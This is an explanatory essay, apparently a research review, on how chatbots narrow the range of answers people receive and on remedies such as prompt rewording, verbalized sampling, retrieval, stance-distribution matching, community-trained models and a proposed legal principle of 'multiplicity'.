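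Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, gets a clearer condition by studying votes. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Suppose that independent voters favour the right option over a wrong one by 40 percentage points. If the leader backs only the wrong option, the right option's expected lead is

0.4 × (1 − π) − π

When π is 10 percent, the right option leads by 26 points. When π is 30 percent, it trails by 2 points, and adding voters only makes the wrong result more certain. Reducing π from 10 to 3.6 percent increases the lead as much as raising the voters' own margin from 40 to 50 points. If many voters copied a chatbot, it would take the leader's role, and even a very good chatbot would sometimes be wrong.

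### Many answers from one model

A single model that gave many different answers would supply some of the diversity people need, but not all of it. For example, a farmer who had thought only of drought could learn from the model's list that soil and seeds were also worth checking.

But repeated answers from one model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes. If n estimates are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

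ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging ten estimates with independent errors leaves 10 percent of the error variance of a single estimate. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates leaves 55 percent, and averaging a thousand leaves about 50 percent. Resampling and averaging reduces the random errors specific to each sample, but not the errors the samples share.

A list of explanations also can't replace independent inquiry. One farmer digs up soil while another compares seeds, and each learns something the other didn't know. They may have staked a season's income on being right, so they look for flaws in each other's conclusions. In Zollman's model, diversity helps when people try different things. If every household gets the same list with drought at the top, most may check drought first, so people across the valley would again be testing the same explanation.

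It therefore matters where the variety is. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated groups whose members differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout. When members differed in knowledge, groups did best in the long run if neighbours knew similar things, because this preserved differences across the whole network. By analogy, three chatbots that each consistently favour a different cause might serve the valley better over time than three that all give the same varied list, provided people use all three and talk to one another. Jain and colleagues focus on variety within a model, partly because increasing it may also make models less like one another. That would help, but it would not make the models' evidence independent.

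### Useful variation and noise

The task determines whether a difference between two answers matters. Jain and colleagues divide tasks into eight kinds, from questions with one correct answer to requests for advice, and define a meaningful difference for each. To test the definitions, they had 22 people judge whether 105 pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Half of the judges saw the definitions, and the two groups' majority verdicts were closely correlated (0.90). Distances between embeddings had a correlation of 0.78 overall with the verdicts of judges who had not seen the definitions, but only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer. A single measure of diversity for every task will therefore count some differences that don't matter.

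The table extends this approach to six familiar kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Useful variation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: how many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods, for someone who is learning | Any total other than nine |
| Medical advice | Other diagnoses that fit the symptoms, or treatments that suit different patients | A dose that changes from one asker to the next |
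| Proofs | Proofs that use different ideas | The same proof in new notation, or an invalid one |
| History | Causes and perspectives that the sources support | Altered dates and invented events |
| Moral questions | Different considerations, each with its best reasons | A verdict that flips when the wording changes |
| Fiction | Different plots, settings and narrators | The same story with new names |

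A single medical conversation can include some questions on which models should agree and others on which their answers should vary. Models should always tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. But a patient with a slow-growing tumour may reasonably choose surgery or monitoring, depending on how they weigh the risks, and a model that always recommends surgery hides that choice. It is therefore better to ask which parts of an answer should vary than to decide whether models should agree on a whole subject.

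It is also hard to tell which questions have only one correct answer. Jain and colleagues give "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of one that does, but the answer is Mexico by population and Argentina by area.

Moral questions are the hardest case because people disagree about whether they have right answers. If they do, agreement among models could be progress, but there is no agreed set of answers to check it against. That is a reason to keep hearing objections, though not to give every position a turn, since few people would want a model to defend slavery in one conversation out of ten. Whether a model should mention that a river may be a being with claims on people depends partly on the unsettled dispute over plural ontologies.

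Whether agreement is a loss also depends on the user's purpose. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often the most useful one. They worry more when someone is learning, comparing or exploring, and when repeated use by many people concentrates attention on the same few examples. One student loses little by reading only Euclid's proof, but a generation of mathematicians who know only that proof could miss useful methods.

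### Orthodox views that nobody challenges

Slater argues in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* that generative AI can hold back the development of ideas even when it accurately reflects its training text. Slater worries, among other things, that orthodox views, whether true or false, will face fewer challenges. A researcher quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) complained that models answered any slightly unorthodox idea by repeating accepted beliefs, which gave "the mistaken impression that there's nothing to explore". In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) describes a loss of "epistemic friction", the philosopher José Medina's term for the resistance between perspectives that lets people question a prevailing worldview.

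The worry is easiest to understand when the orthodox view is false. According to Radomski and colleagues, some researchers found bacteria in the stomach after Palmer's paper but went on believing that healthy stomachs are sterile. A chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1960 would presumably have given them the same answer. But they dismissed the bacteria without a chatbot, so orthodoxy can survive contrary evidence without AI. A modern researcher can also ask a model for the strongest objections to a theory, which might make the theory easier to challenge. AI-assisted grant proposals have been less distinctive than others, which fits Slater's worry, but the scientists may have used AI for their more routine projects.

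John Stuart Mill argued that even true beliefs need challenges, because people who never hear a belief disputed will hold it as "dead dogma". Someone who vaccinates a child on a chatbot's advice gets the benefit without being able to defend the theory, but understanding matters when circumstances change. A farmer who knows to rotate crops, but not why, can't tell when it would be safe to break the rule. A model could avoid much of this loss by giving its reasons, even if its conclusion never varied.

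### Textbooks, television and search engines

Earlier institutions also gave large numbers of people the same account of the world. In some countries, all pupils learn history from a government-approved textbook. British viewers had only one television broadcaster, the BBC, until 1955. Search engines show many people the same few top results. This similarity did not end disagreement, and it had benefits too, since people who share some facts can argue about what to do.

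Chatbots operate on a larger scale than textbooks. A textbook covers one subject for one age group, usually in one country, and a neighbouring country's textbook may contradict it. The same chatbot can answer questions about history, illness and farming in dozens of countries, though its answers vary somewhat with the language of the question. But a reader can usually get an opposing view from a chatbot by asking for it, which isn't possible with a textbook.

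The conversations are also private. When a broadcaster made a mistake, millions of people heard it at once, and anyone could write in or publish a reply. A chatbot can repeat a mistake in a million separate conversations without any user learning that others received it too. Nautilus compares this to the film *Her*, whose hero doesn't know that his AI companion has similar relationships with thousands of other people. The magazine predicts "a massive intellectual leveling" if nothing interrupts the process. The evidence so far is much less dramatic, but privacy makes any levelling harder to notice. Researchers had to send the same questions to dozens of models to find out how often the answers repeat.

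Finally, chatbots can seem neutral because their answers often merge many sources into one calm voice. Newspapers, by contrast, have owners and known politics, textbooks name their authors, and search results show which site each page comes from. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) observes that people imagine intelligence in anything that can hold a conversation, as they did with the primitive chatbot Eliza in the 1960s. They may therefore treat an answer as the considered view of an adviser, and similar answers from several chatbots as the views of several advisers. Someone in the valley who hears on the radio that drought is to blame, then hears the same from a neighbour who listens to that programme, can work out that this is one opinion. Any common source is harder to see when the explanation comes from three chatbots made by three companies.

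## What can widen the range of answers?

Anyone who suspects that a chatbot has given the standard answer can ask for another. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, such follow-up questions produced more names than separate requests did. Other measures require more power than a user has. A company can change the instructions and documents its chatbot receives, a developer can retrain the model, and a government can make rules for companies and developers.

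A larger set of answers can still share the same assumptions about what exists. Haghighi and colleagues ask whether a system connects a way of understanding to particular people and places, and whether its actions are consistent with the views it expresses. For example, a chatbot might mention that some cultures regard rivers as living beings, then recommend a bigger pump. The remark doesn't identify which cultures hold this view or affect the advice, so it is closer to a caricature of a way of understanding than to an example of one.

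### Rewording the request

The Stanford critics who wrote *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested whether a different prompt makes answers more varied. They asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, such as love, travel and the Internet, 50 times for each wording. The plain request was "Write a metaphor about" the topic. They compared it with five rewordings:

- Write a creative metaphor.
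- Write an original, memorable one that avoids clichés.
- Draw on an unexpected domain.
- Write as a poet known for startling imagery.
- Think of the metaphor most language models would produce, then choose a different approach.

All five increased the average distance between answers' embeddings, both within each model and across the whole pool. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the pooled average from 0.34 to 0.44. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so longer text does not explain the increase.

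Embeddings can differ because of wording alone, so the critics also had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers to the plain request and to two of its rewordings by core idea.

| | Plain request | Poet | Avoid the usual metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest idea, share of classifiable answers | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Commonest idea, share of all answers | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

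The favourite idea clearly became less common. The rise in the number of ideas was small enough to be chance, but this is weak evidence that the prompts add no ideas, because an idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers shared it. A metaphor that appeared once was labelled unclassifiable, and the share of unclassifiable answers grew from 20 percent to around 40 percent. Some of these answers may contain new ideas and some may be muddled, and the method can't separate the two. The critics also did not test whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors.

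The prompts did less to increase the differences between models. On the distance measure, four of the five prompts made the models' typical answers slightly more alike, although two other measures showed small increases in variety between models. Someone who uses the poet prompt will therefore probably get more varied answers from one chatbot, but trying a second may add little variety.

Asking a model to be original also seems a poor way to get answers based on another ontology, since it may describe a river in a startling way that doesn't reflect how anyone understands rivers. Prompts that describe a worldview work better, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues found with their mindfulness prompt. But the user has to know the worldview well enough to describe it, and giving only a label, such as a nationality, tends to produce stereotypes.

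### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 models and concluded that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Inference is when a finished model answers questions, so this seems to rule out prompting as a remedy.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Karouzos and colleagues did not try rewording the prompts. The one change they tested at inference was blocking the model's reasoning, and they cite earlier evidence that changing the temperature does not recover the lost diversity either. The critics' experiment shows that rewording prompts can raise measured diversity after training. But it included no base models for comparison, so it can't show how much of the original diversity comes back.

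The two studies are compatible if the claim means that prompting leaves some of the loss in place, but the prompting results count against it if it means that nothing done at inference helps. Measuring how much of the loss remains would require an experiment that compares prompts on a tuned model with its base model.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison for a method they call verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for several answers at once and a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A user can read all five, or a program can draw one at random.

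They explain that tuning makes a model give the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore gets a very common joke, while a request for a distribution gets a spread of jokes that may resemble the spread in the pretraining text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a public collection of training text. Direct requests kept returning states such as California and Texas. Asking for a distribution also helps because tuned models can often describe a distribution but not sample from it, and here the model only has to write the distribution down.

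Poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieves nearly all of the gain, and asking for probabilities adds little. Probabilities help more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. In one comparison on simple questions, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid ones with a plain request and 87 percent with a request for probabilities. Someone who wants a list of possible causes can probably ask for one without probabilities.

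The comparison with a base model measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 family of models. The base model scored 45.4 percent. After preference training, the model scored 10.8 percent with direct prompting and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the diversity lost in tuning. This supports the milder reading of Karouzos and colleagues' claim, at least for poems from one family of models. Full recovery may not be desirable, since some of a base model's variety comes from off-topic answers.

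Asking for many answers at once also requires fewer requests. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced two destinations, while a single request for a distribution produced about 35. The reported entropies correspond to an effective number of 16 to 19 destinations.

This variety can also be realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked by a persuader to donate to a children's charity, and compared the results with real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to what real people gave.

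The basic version of the method lowered the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking for too many answers at once made them worse. The probabilities can also mislead. If a chatbot lists "drought, 0.6", the number may reflect how often writers blame drought, but a farmer could easily take it for the chance that drought ruined this harvest.

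Verbalized sampling aims to recover the pretraining distribution, so it can't supply what the training text never contained. It may also miss the rarer ontologies in that text, because all five causes in a list can treat the river as a water supply. A user could ask for five accounts of what the river is, but would probably get only a line or two on each. The user would do better to choose one account and ask the chatbot to work through the whole problem from that view, saying who holds it and what they would do next.

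### Other languages, sources and models

A model can also vary the language in which it reasons before answering. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing reasoning languages increases the diversity of a model's output and broadens its coverage of cultural knowledge and values. This fits the evidence that models recall some local facts better in the local language. The method is easy for developers to try, but it favours languages with plenty of written text, and a model that recalls more facts about a culture, such as its festivals, may still not reason from that culture's assumptions.

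Retrieval raised the diversity of claims in Wright and colleagues' study, but it can only draw on the collection it searches. A farming service could add local-language archives and transcripts of elders' testimony to the usual web pages. Somebody would have to pay for the recording and translation, get permission, and check the material for errors. Retrieval could help meet Haghighi and colleagues' demand for particular people and places, because an answer can quote a named elder about a named lake. But when a model summarizes this material, it may turn an account of what people owe the river into advice about managing water, and the reader wouldn't know the meaning had changed.

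People can also consult several models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router, a program that chooses which model to use for each question. The gain is limited because models from different companies share many preferred answers and errors.

A second model helps with ontology only on some questions. The models Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied gave different answers about whether tradition is a source of knowledge, so switching models could matter there, but not on the many questions they all answered the same way.

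### Changing the model itself

Developers can change what post-training did to a model's weights, and anyone with the weights of both the base model and the tuned one can try to partly reverse it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of the pretrained layers (successive stages of computation) in a tuned model. This increased the variety of answers to open questions in three model families while keeping most answers correct. The gain remained when the researchers also used verbalized sampling, so restoring layers and changing the prompt can work together.

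Developers can also change the training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend training on more varied example answers, but suspect that this only delays the narrowing, since the two main training routes they studied ended at a similar level of diversity. The kind of reward also seems to matter. Among models trained without example answers, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. But these models were much less accurate than the fully trained ones.

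Karouzos and colleagues suggest changes to the algorithm to preserve more variety at the end of training, such as reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty or dropping the penalty. They did not test these changes in isolation. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis gives reason to doubt that reversing the order would help, and Sinha and colleagues' gives reason to doubt that dropping the penalty would.

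### Setting how often each perspective appears

Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct solution. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training then looks for the highest reward that keeps the model close to that mix. They add a second penalty to the usual objective, which becomes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) × KL(p ‖ q)

Here q is the target mix of perspectives, p is the mix the model produces, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. If p_R is the mix that ordinary training would produce, the best mix is

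p* ∝ p_R^(1−a) · q^a, where a = β / (β + η)

In the earlier example, 60 percent of the model's answers attributed failed harvests to the weather before tuning, and these answers earned 0.1 more reward than those that attributed them to farming. At β = 50, ordinary training raises the share of weather answers to 99.6 percent. A developer who treats the two explanations as perspectives might instead set a target of 60 percent weather and 40 percent farming.

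| Penalty for missing the target | Blames the weather | Blames the farming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Weak (η = 50) | 95% | 5% |
| Strong (η = 1) | 62% | 38% |

The penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the answers that blame farming, tuning still favors those with higher rewards, so the developer can get the mix of perspectives without giving up the benefits of tuning.

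The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model identifies questions that involve a given disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and a judge model places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two poles. Answers earn extra reward when their pole or position appears less often than in the target distribution.

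Dierking and colleagues trained a small Llama model in two runs, each time rewarding one side of one cultural dimension and setting a target distribution for another. The model's answers moved closer to the target, with KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. But answers still narrowed on the rewarded dimension, which had no target. In the first run, the model's default probability of taking the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent. A developer would therefore have to identify in advance every disagreement worth protecting and set a target for it.

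The evidence is preliminary, and the improvement depends on how the judge identifies each position. The researchers also pool the answers to all the relevant questions, because measuring the mix separately for each question would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always giving individualist answers about work and collectivist answers about family, even though people asking about either topic would see only one side.

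### Who sets the target?

The researchers set the target in these experiments, and in a commercial product the developer presumably would. One target split the answers evenly between the two sides and gave no weight to the neutral position. Much of the improvement in that run came from neutral answers falling from 24 to 14 percent, though some users might have preferred a neutral answer. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of how to choose targets to future work.

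Each obvious rule for setting the mix of answers has a problem. Suppose 2 percent of a country's people, most of them in one valley, regard the river as a being. A target based on the national population would include their view in two answers out of a hundred, which is hardly different from leaving it out. Equal shares for the two views would include it in fifty, which most of the country would find strange. A target based on the valley's own population might suit the valley, but someone would have to decide where the valley ends. For a factual question, such as whether rainfall was low, the mix should follow the evidence rather than the number of people who hold each view.

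A target also leaves each user's answer to chance. Someone who asks whether to move in with ageing parents might get an individualist answer, while a neighbour who asks the same question gets a collectivist one. For personal questions, it seems better to keep the model steerable and let people choose a perspective, or to describe both views in one answer. A target is more useful for the many questions where users do not know that they could choose a perspective.

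The method is weakest on ontology because it needs a scale before it can count answers. A scale from "the farmers come first" to "the town comes first" cannot represent the view that people owe something to the river. A model could match the target perfectly on that scale and still treat the river as a water supply in every answer. Comparisons between answers have a similar limit. Haghighi and colleagues observe that raters usually see only a few options, so their choices cannot reward a view that is missing from all of them. People who hold such a view would need to help write the options and the scale, not just rate the answers.

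### Models that communities train

For *Not the Only One* (N'TOO), the artist Stephanie Dinkins recorded oral histories with members of her family and trained a conversational system on them. Haghighi and colleagues use it as an example of groundedness because it draws on what particular people said rather than on a general description of a family like theirs.

The wider range of answers comes with lower competence. Dinkins describes N'TOO's answers as limited and quirky, though sometimes insightful, and compares talking to it with talking to a two-year-old. People should not rely on it for answers such as the dose of a medicine. Haghighi and colleagues value the imperfection as a reminder that situated knowledge resists abstraction. That makes sense for an artwork, but it would not satisfy a farmer whose crop has failed.

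A community that wanted a more useful model could tune an existing open model on its own records. Skobelev and colleagues' results with survey answers suggest that this may not require a huge amount of data. But the model would still be influenced by its pretraining. It might learn the elders' vocabulary and still reason about the river as a resource, and it is an open question how much of the original ontology survives such tuning. Testers from the community could check for this by asking the model for practical advice and seeing whether its answer follows from what the elders hold to be true.

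Community models also let the people whose knowledge they contain decide what to record, what to keep private and when to correct the model. This control gives community models a better chance of avoiding caricature than any other measure here. They still may not preserve a way of life, because a model of the elders can't replace the work of looking after the lakes. The benefit would also stay local unless larger chatbots consulted such models and quoted them faithfully.

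### Multiplicity as a legal principle

Existing principles for governing AI, such as transparency and data security, do not address the narrowing of answers. In an Indiana Law Journal article, law professor Michal Shur-Ofry therefore proposes a new principle, "multiplicity". Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) explains that, under this principle, systems should expose users to different options and narratives, or at least alert them that others exist. In one of Shur-Ofry's examples, ChatGPT was asked for important people of the 19th century and gave plausible but largely English-speaking figures, such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria.

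Under the proposal, developers would build multiplicity into their products, for example by making it easy to raise the temperature or by clearly telling users that other answers are possible. Policy would also support a variety of AI systems so people can get a second opinion. Shur-Ofry adds that people need to understand why models lean toward popular answers, so that they ask follow-up questions and compare answers.

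The temperature control is the least promising of these ideas, because it mostly changes wording and some newer models no longer offer it. A notice that other answers exist would be easy to add, but people may ignore it, as they seem to have ignored the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. A button that produced a different answer would probably do more. A second opinion from another system is useful only if the systems differ, so a policy that increased the number of companies without changing what they train on might achieve little.

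A law would also need a way to measure the range of answers, and a bad measure could encourage caricature. If regulators counted the cultures an answer mentions, developers could comply by adding a paragraph of cultural labels to every answer. A better law might require developers to publish how often their models give the same answer to a fixed set of open questions, with human answers for comparison. This would still miss any assumption that the question writers all shared.

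### What developers tell their models to do

Some developers already publish rules for how their models should present different perspectives. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly, and give the strongest arguments for each if a user asks. It should not give unsupported claims the same standing as well-supported ones. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including in August 2026.

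These rules mostly concern the content of a single conversation. A model could follow them perfectly by giving everyone the same balanced paragraph.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses homogenization more directly. It asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. On contested questions, it says Claude should offer balanced information and be able to argue for a position in terms that the people who hold it would recognize. That is a good standard for telling a fair account of a worldview from a caricature, and it suggests that the people who hold the worldview should be the judges.

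A written rule does not show how a model behaves, and rules about balance may never apply where ontology matters most. Such rules call for several views on questions that look contested, such as those about abortion, but "Why did the harvest fail?" and "What is a human?" do not look contested to someone who shares the usual assumptions.

Anthropic has trained models partly by having them criticize and revise their own answers according to written principles. Haghighi and colleagues say it is unclear whether this self-criticism can widen a model's ontological assumptions. A model that has only ever treated a river as a water supply may check its answer for balance and find nothing to correct.
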